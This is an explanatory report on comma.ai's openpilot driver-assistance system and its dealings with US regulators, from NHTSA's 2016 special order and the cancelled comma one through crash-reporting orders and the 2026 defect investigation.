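# comma.ai and US regulation of driver-assistance systems

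## What can NHTSA require of a driver-assistance company, and why did comma.ai cancel its first product in 2016?

comma.ai is an American company that sells a driver-assistance device for cars that people already own. The owner mounts the device on the windscreen, and its software, openpilot, then steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. George Hotz started the company in his garage. He had already made his name as a hacker, one of the first to break into the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, as the Eno Center for Transportation recounted in *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016). In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates the safety of vehicles and vehicle equipment, opened a defect investigation into comma.ai's products after five crashes and three deaths. The company's first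 encounter with the agency came ten years earlier, over a product that never went on sale.

A comma device controls a car through hardware the car already has. Many recent cars have steering, throttle and brakes that respond to electronic messages, because the carmaker's own lane-keeping and cruise control need them. These messages travel over the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic parts. The comma device uses a camera to work out where the car should go, then sends its own messages over that network, replacing the carmaker's decisions about when and how much to steer, accelerate or brake. The device can be fairly cheap because it adds no motors to the car. Because it shares a network with the car's other electronic parts, a regulator would want to know what else it might disturb.

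### The SAE levels

comma.ai presents openpilot as a Level 2 system. The levels come from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. The table follows the account in the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
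| 0 | Warns the driver, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help on one of the two |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road and stays ready to take over at all times |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions, such as traffic jams | Takes over when the system reaches its limits |
| 4 | Drives without help inside a limited area, as robotaxis do in Phoenix and Los Angeles | Need not drive |
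| 5 | Drives anywhere | Need not drive (nobody sells such a car) |

Responsibility for driving shifts from the human to the system between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may hold its lane for an hour without help, but the human is still the driver throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving as long as its operating conditions are met.

NHTSA uses these levels in its guidance and proposed rules, but its legal powers over defects don't depend on them. A Level 2 label shows the buyer who is supposed to be driving, but not whether the product is safe enough to sell.

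### What NHTSA can require

No car or car part needs NHTSA's approval before it goes on sale in the United States. NHTSA stated in a legal interpretation that it "does not approve or certify vehicles or items of equipment". Instead, it writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum requirements for things like mirrors, seat belts and brake hoses, and each maker certifies that its own products comply. NHTSA later tests some products for compliance.

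A manufacturer has nothing to certify if no standard covers its product. SEMA, the trade association for aftermarket parts (parts an owner adds after buying the car), tells its members that most of their products fall outside the standards. The standards also mostly don't cover driver assistance. The Congressional Research Service listed eleven NHTSA rulemakings on automated vehicles since 2018. By March 2026, the agency had finished one, on protecting occupants. Only one of the eleven is aimed at Level 2 systems, and it concerns crash reports. None would set a minimum for how well a Level 2 system steers or how closely it monitors its driver.

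NHTSA's main leverage is its power to demand information. Under section 30166 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, it may inspect records and premises, hold hearings and summon witnesses. It may also order "any person", by general or special order, to answer specific questions, under oath if it wishes. A federal court can enforce the order and punish disobedience as contempt. Violations can also bring civil penalties. A 2015 law raised the maximum from $5,000 to $21,000, with a ceiling of $105 million for a related series of violations, effective March 2016. NHTSA can use this power before a product goes on sale.

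The next step is a finding of defect. The statute defines "defect" loosely, and court decisions have made the definition more precise. NHTSA (2016) summarised those decisions in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners. "Significant" means more than a trivial number, and need not be a large share. NHTSA does not have to find the engineering cause if the record of failures is bad enough. If it does know the cause, as it may with software, it does not have to wait for failures.

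To justify a recall, a defect must also create an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA assesses that risk by the crashes and injuries it expects the defect to cause. For the worst hazards, such as loss of control of the vehicle, the expected number hardly matters.

NHTSA then applied this reasoning to driver assistance. As an example, it wrote that a semi-autonomous system may be an unreasonable risk if it lets a driver give up control but does not adequately allow for a distracted driver who must take it back. On this view, the maker has to design for inattentive drivers, and a warning to pay attention may not be enough. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, but NHTSA published it on 23 September 2016, about five weeks before it wrote to Hotz.

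NHTSA can order a recall if a manufacturer does not act on a defective product, even if no standard covers it. The manufacturer must then notify owners and pay for the repair or replacement. Manufacturers must also report safety defects they find themselves.

These powers clearly cover companies that make hardware for cars, even if they don't make cars. The U.S. Code defines "motor vehicle equipment" to include a part sold "as an accessory or addition to a motor vehicle", and anyone who makes or assembles such equipment counts as a manufacturer. In a letter about the Noggin Nest, an add-on for child seats, NHTSA used a two-part test for accessories that considered whether a substantial portion of the product's expected use was with the equipment in question, and whether ordinary vehicle users would buy and use it. A windscreen-mounted device that drives the car easily passes both parts.

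NHTSA's authority over software on its own is a little less certain than its authority over a physical device. The statute's definition of motor vehicle equipment does not mention software, so that authority depends more on how the agency interprets the definition. In the bulletin, NHTSA wrote that it considers software, including aftermarket updates, to be motor vehicle equipment. Some commenters had disputed this, and the agency promised a later interpretation on when a portable device or app counts as an accessory.

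The U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023) also bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a car carries to meet a federal standard. The rule does not cover private owners. A garage would break it by removing a required mirror to make room for a gadget and returning the car to the road, but an owner who did the same at home would not, although the car might still violate state inspection or traffic laws. comma.ai is covered as a manufacturer, but its customers install its products themselves, and the section does not specify whether selling them a kit for that purpose would count as disabling equipment.

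### The comma one

Hotz presented the comma one in September 2016 at TechCrunch Disrupt, a start-up conference in San Francisco. It was to cost $999, plus $24 a month for software updates. He planned to sell it through Kickstarter before Christmas and then on Amazon (Lienert and Somerville, 2016, *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators*). The first version would work only in the San Francisco Bay Area, on certain Hondas and the Acura ILX, which already had lane-keeping and a front radar. The box sat where the rearview mirror normally goes.

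The device was not finished. On a test drive that September with two Reuters reporters, it lost its connection to the sensors that locate other cars, and Hotz had to leave the motorway, restart the car and reboot. The car also had trouble steering itself onto on-ramps, and he had to grab the wheel. He blamed the problems on an early "alpha build".

On 20 October comma.ai published a blog post on the product's safety and legality, which Crowe (2016) reprinted in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*. The company described the comma one as an "advanced driver assistance system", in effect a better version of the lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control that Honda already sold, with the driver still responsible for all of the driving. The company argued that the product should be legal wherever Honda's systems were, because it provided "no new functionality". It guaranteed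 that the driver could take back full control at once by pressing either pedal or the cancel button, and that the software would stay within the same limits on steering, braking and acceleration as Honda's own system.

Hackaday, a website for hardware hobbyists, saw the post as a change of focus from "self-driving car" to driver assistance, presumably to get around legal requirements. That is partly fair, since the label was more prominent than before and came at a convenient time, but Hotz had made the underlying argument earlier. In January 2016, the California Department of Motor Vehicles sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and Hotz replied that the state's rules did not apply because the driver had to monitor the system constantly. In September, he called the product a "fancy cruise control" in a call with a reporter, according to Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The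 Safety*.

The post's legal reasoning was weaker than the label. No federal rule made a product lawful because it did the same thing as one already on the market. Honda had designed and tested its system for its own car and was responsible for any defects in it. comma.ai proposed to send different commands through the same hardware, and would be responsible for those commands.

### The letter and the special order

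On 27 October NHTSA sent Hotz a letter along with a special order. The two had different purposes, and much of the later argument comes from confusing them.

In the letter, NHTSA wrote that it was concerned the product would put customers and other road users at risk, and it "strongly" encouraged Hotz not to sell or deploy it until he could ensure that it was safe. Responding to the blog post, the agency wrote that it was "insufficient to assert" that the product "does not remove any of the driver's responsibilities from the task of driving", because some drivers would very likely use it in ways that went beyond its intended purpose. The agency was applying the reasoning of the September bulletin to a particular product. NHTSA did not tell Hotz to cancel the product. It warned that it could prohibit the sale if it found the device defective, according to Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup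 Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), but it had made no such finding.

In the special order the agency demanded answers. Hotz had until 10 November, two weeks, to respond under oath to 15 requests. Tatarevic, in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, went through them one by one. They fall into these groups:

- How an owner installs the device, how its features differ from those the car already has, and how a driver uses it, with copies of the instructions (1 to 3).
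- The roads, areas, speeds, traffic, weather and times of day in which it is safe, what the driver has to do, and the testing or analysis behind those answers (4 and 5).
- The steps comma.ai had taken or planned for safe operation, such as automatic shut-off and owner education (6).
- Which cars it supports, how the company had checked for unintended effects on them, and what the device does in a car it does not support (7 to 9).
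- Whether the company had analysed the effect on federal safety standards, and in particular on Standard 111, which covers rearview mirrors (10 to 12).
- When and where sales would begin, when shipping would begin, and anything else that supported the product's safety (13 to 15).

The penalty of up to $21,000 a day applied only to late or incomplete answers. Hotz could have replied by the deadline and launched anyway, though NHTSA might later have found a defect. The amount was the ordinary legal maximum, not a figure NHTSA had chosen for comma.ai.

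Hotz answered on Twitter the next day. He wrote that this was the first he had heard from the agency and that "they open with threats. No attempt at a dialog." He said he preferred "building amazing tech" to dealing with regulators and lawyers, which "isn't worth it." In a third tweet, he cancelled the comma one, announced that the company would explore other products and markets, and ended with "Hello from Shenzhen, China." He also complained that NHTSA had never asked for a test drive.

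### Two readings of the episode

Most of the trade press sided with the agency. The Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy group, called most of the questions "fairly pedestrian" and thought NHTSA was treating comma.ai like everyone else in the industry. Jalopnik argued that a request for information is how a regulator opens a dialogue. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *This Is the Latest Example of Silicon Valley's Disdain for Regulations*, attributed the cancellation to the tech industry's dislike of rules. Tatarevic thought a company weeks from launch could have answered the questions in a day.

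A company could probably answer about half of the list in a day. Any company about to ship a product has installation instructions and a launch date. The requests for test results, checks on unintended effects and an analysis of federal standards are quick to answer only if someone has already done the work. Tatarevic himself suspected that some of this work was missing, because Hotz appeared to be sending commands over the car's network in an ad hoc way, without Honda's cooperation, through a type of plug that fits almost any modern car. A small company could truthfully have replied that it had done little formal analysis, but it would have had to swear to that in a document that NHTSA could later use against it.

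The mirror was a more concrete problem. The Eno Center called it the design's "fatal flaw" because the box replaced equipment that Standard 111 requires. Moving the box would probably have fixed this, and comma.ai's later devices sit on the windscreen.

Hotz had a better case than the tone of his tweets suggests. In Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016), Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, pointed out that much of the letter would also apply to Tesla, whose Autopilot relied on the driver to pay attention. Lienert and Somerville noted that many carmakers used the same disclaimer that NHTSA had just called insufficient. Templeton expected the burden to fall more heavily on tiny companies, which lack the test teams and compliance departments that large ones have. He also thought some of the questions would be harder to answer for a system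 built on a neural network, whose decisions even its makers cannot fully explain, than for Autopilot. He argued that Autopilot might never have got started if the agency had behaved this way a few years earlier.

Templeton saw some merit in the agency's worry, writing that the better a system like this gets, the more its drivers trust it and look away. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had died in May 2016 when the car failed to brake for a lorry turning across its path, and NHTSA was still investigating. NHTSA's prediction about misuse has held up. The Congressional Research Service cites studies in which drivers of partly automated cars lost vigilance, supervised badly and relied on the system too much. Templeton asked whether Tesla had received such a letter. NHTSA later sent Tesla a special order, under the same section of the statute, about changes to its driver assistance.

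Engadget's *Geohot cancels his self-driving add-on amid legal scrutiny* (2016) found only one line in NHTSA's letter that could reasonably count as a threat, the sentence about penalties, and noted that the letter ended with contact details for a member of the agency's legal staff. Hotz was right that a binding order is an unfriendly first contact. But the September bulletin had strongly encouraged makers of automated technology to raise safety concerns with NHTSA before launch, and by his own account he had not contacted the agency.

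American law does not require approval before a driver-assistance product is sold. But a letter urging delay, with questions to be answered under oath and a daily penalty, can have a similar effect on a company with a few million dollars and an unfinished product. This is the strongest argument for Hotz's complaint, though he did not make it. NHTSA had the power to ask its questions, and they were fair. It did not have to block the product, because Hotz cancelled it himself within a day.

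The order did not force Hotz to cancel the product. He gave distaste for regulators as his reason, and the Eno Center guessed that the oath and the fines had scared him off. The state of the prototype and the position of the mirror probably made the decision easier, though he did not mention either. He gave up selling a finished product but kept the technology, and about five weeks later he released the software as open source, as Fortune (2016) reported.

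## How has comma.ai sold driver assistance since 2016, and what has Hotz said about regulators?

On 30 November 2016 comma.ai posted the source code of openpilot on GitHub, together with plans for a device to run it, the Neo. Electrek pointed out that "neo" is an anagram of "one", and the Neo was close to the comma one that Hotz had cancelled, but it was not for sale and owners had to build their own. *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* (Tatarevic, 2016) lists the parts as a OnePlus 3 smartphone, a small circuit board to connect it to the car's CAN bus, a 3D-printed case, cooling parts and cables. They cost about $700 from six online suppliers, and comma.ai provided a detailed assembly guide. The software worked on two cars, the 2016 Acura ILX and the 2016 Honda Civic Touring, if they already had the carmaker's own driver assistance.

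Hotz wanted people to build the Neo because he wanted their driving data. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, reported Hotz's estimate that 100 home-built Neos would give comma.ai the second-largest self-driving network in the world, behind Tesla's. He compared the plan to Google giving away Android to keep people on its network. The company had redesigned parts of the Neo to make it easier for hobbyists to build, and Hotz still hoped partners would turn it into a product.

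Hotz was just as open about the legal motive. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016) quotes him as saying that "NHTSA only regulates physical products that are sold" and calling open-source software "a whole lot more like speech". Webber (2016), in *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit*, quotes him making the same point about the hardware plans: "We're not selling a product". He did not tell NHTSA or the California Department of Motor Vehicles about the release beforehand.

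### Free code and the law

An NHTSA spokesman told Korosec that the agency had no comment, and the agency did not answer a request from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, called the release "absolutely outrageous" and said that NHTSA had the authority to review free add-on features too.

The agency's silence did not mean that it agreed with Hotz. His argument had some basis in the statute's definition of equipment, but he presented it as settled law even though NHTSA had already counted software as equipment in its September bulletin. The argument also depended on comma.ai selling nothing, and the company soon began selling products.

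Private lawsuits were a separate risk. Several lawyers considered who would pay if openpilot caused a crash for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?*, and most thought the user would. comma.ai had released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code and disclaims any warranty. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared code to instructions, which the First Amendment generally protects even when they are dangerous to follow. Lawrence Rosen, a specialist in open-source law, agreed that the code was "not a product".

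There were weak points, though:

- Heather Meeker, a software lawyer, said that no contract can sign away product liability for personal injury. A court can also treat someone who gives a thing away as a seller. Her example was a person who hands out free lightbulbs that explode.
- Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, did not know whether a court would count the software as a product.
- Michael Overly, who drafts software licences, said that the licence binds only the person who downloads the code. An injured pedestrian has agreed to nothing and could sue for negligence.
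- Rosen thought that encouraging unsafe use, or failing to warn users properly, could also create a risk.

Overly proposed an extra agreement under which the user would cover the developer's losses. openpilot's repository now has such a clause, under which any user "shall indemnify and hold harmless" the company against claims that result from using the software. The pedestrian can still sue comma.ai, but the user would ultimately pay if they have the money.

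Hotz told the magazine that the code wasn't his, because the company had released it, and that "we can easily defend against any frivolous lawsuits".

### From plans to a device without software

TechYes reported that in January 2017 Neodriven, a small company led by former Tesla employee Matt Schulwitz, began selling a ready-built version of the Neo for $1,495. Comma.ai had just backed away from selling finished hardware itself.

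Hobbyists built their own devices. Brown, writing for the engineering site Electronics360, described a Honda Civic owner named Jorgenson who ordered a case online and soldered the board himself. His car sometimes pulled to the right until comma.ai fixed the problem with a software update. Brown noted that owners have much more freedom than companies to modify their cars, and comma.ai sought to benefit from that freedom. But the update complicates the comparison with speech, because comma.ai was maintaining a system in use on public roads and changing how someone else's car steered.

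The company returned to selling hardware in 2017, starting with an accessory called the Panda. Reason's *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage* described it as an $88 dongle that plugs into a car and reads detailed data about its operation. The article also described Chffr, an app that turns a phone into a dashcam. comma.ai presented both as ways to collect data, but the Panda later became the link through which openpilot sends commands to the car.

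By 2019 comma.ai was selling a complete device. In *George Hotz*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode from that year, Hotz described it as "a phone in a plastic case" with a camera facing the road, another facing the driver, and a connection to the car. "It's sold with no software," he said, so owners installed openpilot themselves. The company supported 45 car models, mostly Hondas and Toyotas, and had about 700 daily users. It took in roughly $100,000 a month and spent twice that.

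Hotz said that openpilot, then approaching version 0.6, would be ready for a consumer product at version 1.0. He set two conditions: nobody could cheat the driver monitoring, and openpilot could not disable the car's own safety features. It met neither condition at the time. He said there were "pretty obvious" ways to fool the monitoring, and openpilot switched off the car's automatic emergency braking whenever it controlled the speed.

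Later models kept the hardware and software separate, although descriptions of the hardware became more direct. Software Engineering Daily's *Special Episode with George Hotz* (2022) introduced the comma three as a device "purpose built to run openpilot". The comma 3X's setup screen lets the owner enter a web address for the software to install, which can be comma.ai's release version of openpilot or a fork, a version that somebody else has modified.

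The 2016 release was at least partly a way to avoid NHTSA, as Hotz himself said. We can only infer that the company sells the device blank for the same reason. Doing so fits the distinction he drew in 2016 between regulated objects and unregulated code, and someone at the company probably noticed that. But when he described the arrangement in 2019, the only reason he gave was that buying the phone this way was easy. It also suits a company whose customers like to modify things.

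The legal benefit is probably small, since a windscreen device built to run openpilot would still count as an accessory under NHTSA's test.

### What comma.ai promises as a Level 2 system

openpilot's repository describes it as "alpha quality software for research purposes only" and adds that it is "not a product". On its documentation page *Safety*, comma.ai calls openpilot an adaptive cruise control and lane-centring system that requires the driver to be alert at all times. It provides the software with "no warranty of fitness for any purpose".

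comma.ai writes that "driver alertness is necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use. It also requires that its system always let the driver take back control immediately and never change the car's path too quickly for the driver to react.

An older comma.ai blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains how the company enforces these. The panda has its own processor and sits between the main device and the car. It starts letting control messages through when the driver turns on cruise control and stops when the driver brakes or cancels it. While the system is on, the panda also limits the commands those messages can carry. The car applies its own limits too, because openpilot uses the same kind of messages as the carmaker's driver assistance. The neural network that chooses the path runs on the main device and can choose badly, but the panda should prevent a bad choice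 from causing a violent swerve.

This design is sensible because engineers can read and test a small program that only blocks and limits messages, whereas nobody can fully check a neural network.

comma.ai has slightly narrowed its override promise since the comma one. The promise now covers only the brake and the cancel button, and no longer the accelerator. The older post partly explains the change. Pressing the accelerator also disengaged standard openpilot, but an optional setting let drivers press it without switching the system off, as Tesla and General Motors allowed. Turning the wheel does not disengage the system either. Hotz thought it didn't need to, because the driver can overpower the motor.

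The limits on steering and braking have changed too. The comma one was to use Honda's limits. comma.ai now cites two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane-keeping systems and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. The company says that a car given the maximum steering command takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. An American motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a typical car about 1.8, so a car in the middle of its lane has a little over 0.9 metres on each side and would reach the line in a little under a second. An attentive driver with hands near the wheel can probably correct that in time, but someone who first has to look up from a phone probably can't.

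comma.ai also writes that it develops openpilot "in good faith to be compliant with FMVSS requirements", meaning the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Since those standards mostly don't cover driver assistance, this commits the company to less than it seems to. The other references have more to do with how openpilot works. comma.ai says it observes the guidelines of ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, and applies strict coding rules such as MISRA C:2012 to the safety-relevant parts. It reports a hazard analysis and a study of how parts might fail, and it tests each release in simulation, on the hardware and in a car. Ten devices in a "testing closet" continuously replay recorded drives. The company names no outside body that has checked any of this.

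These protections all guard against wrong actions by the car, so they don't help when it fails to act. According to the blog post, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system, and a driver must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action. Doing nothing is safe only if the driver is ready to act instead. In 2019 Hotz named stopped cars as one of openpilot's main weaknesses, for example when it approaches a red light at 55 miles an hour, because it is hard to distinguish a stationary car from a signpost by radar. Openpilot can fail to brake there without breaking any of its limits, so avoiding a crash depends on whether the driver is watching.

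### Driver monitoring and forks

comma.ai's answer to that problem has improved a good deal. At the 2016 release Hotz's safeguard was a timer: Consumer Watchdog's account has the software shutting down and slowing the car after six minutes if the driver did not actively keep it on. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers six miles in that time. The phone had a camera facing the driver, but Tatarevic reported that it would not record any data.

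By 2019 openpilot used that camera to track the direction of the driver's head, because the image was too coarse to track the eyes reliably. How long a driver could look away depended on the car's speed. comma.ai had just hired someone to work on monitoring full time, and Hotz wanted the system to detect phones and sleeping drivers. He said he would consider openpilot alpha software until the company could enforce the rule that drivers pay attention. His explanation gives the label, which is still in the repository, a more specific meaning than the usual legal caution.

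The blog post compared comma.ai's approach with those of larger companies. openpilot used both a camera, like General Motors' Super Cruise, and a sensor to detect hands on the wheel, like Tesla's Autopilot. comma.ai would accept a fork that used only one of them, "as long as Tesla does". It therefore based its minimum requirement on a competitor's practice, which is perhaps understandable since there was no federal minimum.

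comma.ai's current rules for forks are stricter in some ways. Developers must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks against excessive steering and braking. If they change any of the safety code, they may not use the openpilot trademark, and their version must keep and pass the full set of safety tests. comma.ai says it will ban developers who break these rules, along with their users, from its servers.

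These penalties are real but limited. The MIT licence already allows anyone to change the code, so comma.ai can withhold little more than its name and its online services. A banned fork could still run on a comma device because the owner chooses what to install, so the company has no sure way to stop an owner from driving with software that breaks its rules.

### The marketing

comma.ai's marketing promises "hands free driving" and hours without intervention. The first claim is compatible with its safety rules, which require the driver to be alert and don't mention hands. The second is harder to reconcile with them. It may well be true of a long motorway drive, but a driver who has done nothing for two hours must still be ready to correct the car within about a second. The company is selling relief from a task that its safety model requires the driver to keep supervising.

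At the first release, comma.ai described openpilot as "on par with Tesla Autopilot at launch" while insisting that the code was not a product. In 2019 Hotz said that openpilot could drive for an hour on a motorway without touching a lane line, while a human would probably touch one twice, though he admitted that the human figure was his own guess. In the same interview he said that openpilot made tens of thousands of mistakes a week, such as going straight when the driver wanted to exit, and that these had "zero consequences" because the humans caught them.

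### Hotz on regulators after 2016

Soon after the release, Hotz gave Bloomberg TV a more specific complaint than the one in his tweets. As Electrek summarised it, his biggest problem was having only ten days to provide a user manual, under oath, for a product he was not yet selling. The ten days were working days, and NHTSA wanted more than the manual. Still, this is a better objection than a general dislike of lawyers, because a start-up that is still changing its product every week has good reason to hesitate before describing it under oath.

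In August 2017, Hotz told Fortune (2017) that self-driving cars needed "nothing but engineers" and that the best thing manufacturers and regulators could do was "stay out of the way of the engineers". Around the same time, he predicted to Reason that a software update would turn openpilot cars into Level 4 cars within five years, which has not happened.

comma.ai paid customers $10,000 to make openpilot work on new models. In a video by Reason, Hotz explained why he would rather reverse-engineer a car than ask its maker for access: "There's no permission to be asked. It's your car." He was talking about carmakers, not NHTSA, but the same view of ownership supports leaving installation to the customer.

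Hotz's tone was different in the 2019 interview. "We are proud to be level two," he said, and he faulted himself for unclear messaging in the early days. He said level 4 would need new hardware and careful thought, not "a magical OTA upgrade" (an update sent over the air), although he had predicted something close to that two years earlier. He had been reading the automotive coding standards and had come to respect the people who wrote them. When Fridman mentioned his friction with NHTSA, Hotz talked about machine learning instead of attacking the agency.

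His views on Tesla had also become more mixed. In 2016 he praised its gradual approach and rated its newest Autopilot "a bit better" than his own system. In 2019 he still thought Tesla would reach full self-driving first, with comma.ai one or two years behind. But he called Elon Musk's claim that Autopilot did not need driver monitoring "stupid", and his main advice to Tesla was to add it. He also wanted Tesla to lower the limit on how hard Autopilot could turn the wheel.

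Hotz reasoned that when a system fails only once in a thousand miles, "you absolutely need driver monitoring", because people stop watching. This is very close to what NHTSA had told him in October 2016, when it wrote that leaving responsibility with the driver was not enough. He did not credit the agency in that interview, but he had come to agree with it on the main safety question.

Hotz reportedly stopped working at comma.ai day to day in 2022 and left the company in November 2025. His role in between is less clear. Software Engineering Daily introduced him in December 2022 as comma.ai's president and "now an intern at Twitter", while the page for The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 221 George Hotz on Open-Source Driving Assistance* (2024) still presented him as running the company. The current safety page and fork rules therefore show company policy, but not necessarily his views.

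Hotz gave his fullest account of liability in the February 2024 Rutt interview. According to a machine-generated summary by TubeGraph, he argued that the SAE levels describe who is liable more than what a car can do. At Level 2, he said, the human is in control at all times and is liable for a crash. comma.ai promises only that "the car will never become uncontrollable", meaning that the brakes will always work and the driver can always overpower the steering. If the device made the brakes fail, the manufacturer might be liable.

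That is consistent with the safety model, but the levels are not law, and a court or NHTSA can still ask whether the maker designed the system badly. Hotz also said that comma.ai certifies its own products to standards such as ISO 26262. That standard is voluntary, so certifying to it is different from the certification that federal law requires.

Hotz had no interest in comma.ai accepting liability above Level 2. The company would try to build software that drives better than a human, and other businesses could use the open-source code to offer a service in which they take responsibility for the driving.

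## How does NHTSA oversee Level 2 systems, and has it treated comma.ai differently from Tesla?

comma.ai may have to report a crash even if the driver is liable. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers of Level 2 systems to report serious crashes that happen while the system is on or shortly after it switches off, whoever was at fault. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), the agency previously relied mainly on news stories, owners' complaints and what companies volunteered. No federal rule sets a minimum for how a Level 2 system performs, so oversight depends mostly on these crash reports and the defect investigations that follow from them.

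### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order on 29 June 2021, under the same section of the statute as its 2016 special order to Hotz. Unlike a special order, which goes to one company, a general order goes to many. NHTSA served this one on 108 companies that day, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). The service list in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) includes "George Hotz, Chief Executive Officer" of comma.ai, along with Tesla, Ford and most other carmakers.

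The order requires reports only from companies that NHTSA names and serves, not from owners or dealers. comma.ai was still on the list of those companies in 2025, with its chief product officer as the contact.

Like the 2016 bulletin, the order treats software as motor vehicle equipment, so it covers openpilot as well as the device. An equipment maker must report crashes of any car whose Level 2 system includes something the company made. So comma.ai must report crashes of cars using its device even when the device runs a fork of openpilot. The fork's developers don't have to report unless NHTSA names them as well.

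Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road in the United States if:

- The system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.
- Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.

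The company must file the report within five calendar days of receiving notice of the crash. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 30-second window matters a good deal for a system like openpilot, which switches off when the driver brakes. Without the window, a crash would not count as a Level 2 crash if the driver braked a second before impact. NHTSA says the window allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is in control.

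"Notice" is also defined broadly, as information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's email or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. But the time limit for reporting starts only when the company receives the information, and it does not have to look for crashes.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the original order's reporting rules for Level 2 systems. Companies no longer have to report within one day, send an update on the tenth day, report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, or file every month regardless of whether they have anything to report. They now send updates only when they learn something new. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators (2021), had asked for much of this at the start, when its comments proposed a single report after five days.

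Under another change, when two companies are responsible for equipment in the same crash, only one now has to report, unless the other has materially different information. If a Toyota with a comma device crashes, both companies may be responsible. comma.ai would often still have to file, because it could hold the device's record of the drive, which Toyota would not have.

### The 2026 renewal

The current order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. The last approval, in March 2023, was for three years. In May, NHTSA requested three more years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), which also opened a final 30-day comment period. Under federal law, nobody has to answer an information request that lacks a valid approval number,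 so a lapse could give companies an argument for not reporting.

NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal and decided to keep the order unchanged. One commenter wanted Level 2 systems removed from the order, but the agency refused because Level 2 reports had already informed "numerous" investigations.

Consumer Reports, the product-testing group, argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies should have to find out about crashes as well as report the ones they hear of. It cited Ford, which learned of two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system about two weeks and a month after they happened. It also objected that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold important details as confidential, including the software version, the account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for.

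NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, and that it checks company reports against police reports, complaints and the press. This does not really answer the objection about Ford, because in that case the information took weeks to reach the company. Under the current order, a company that collects little crash data has less to report. Requiring companies to search for crash information would cost more, but it would remove that advantage.

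The carmakers would prefer a formal rule to an order. Their 2026 comments also asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, but NHTSA refused. The case for a rule is fairly strong, because NHTSA can amend an order and choose whom to serve, while a rule normally requires it to publish a draft and respond to comments. NHTSA plans to turn the order into regulations through a rulemaking. A rule could also cover every company that meets its definitions, so it might apply to the makers of forks, which the carmakers probably did not intend.

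### When did comma.ai first report a crash?

Under the original order, comma.ai's first monthly filing was due on 15 July 2021, even if it had no crashes to report. By 15 May 2022, twelve companies had reported 392 Level 2 crashes. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla, Honda and Subaru reported the most. News coverage at the time listed the other nine as Ford, Toyota, BMW, General Motors, Aptiv, Hyundai, Lucid, Porsche and Volkswagen. comma.ai was not among the twelve, and its first crash report came later.

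Comma.ai has filed at least one crash report since. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, searched NHTSA's public data for the five crash reports cited in the new investigation and found four. One of them is comma.ai's report of a fatal crash in February 2026. The company's first crash report therefore probably dates from between May 2022 and early 2026.

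A gap like that does not mean there were no crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers of Level 2 systems may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and that a company with good data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more. The agency also doesn't collect mileage or fleet size with the reports, so the totals can't be used to tell whose system is safer.

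### Tesla's record

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver assistance far more than anyone else's. The table also includes its BlueCruise case against Ford.

| Case | Subject | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot (PE21020, then EA22002) | Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, later driver attention in general | Closed in April 2024, after a recall |
| Autopilot recall query (RQ24009) | Whether the recall fixed the problem | Opened in April 2024, still open in late 2025 |
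| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility (PE24031, then EA26002) | Crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust | Upgraded to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 |
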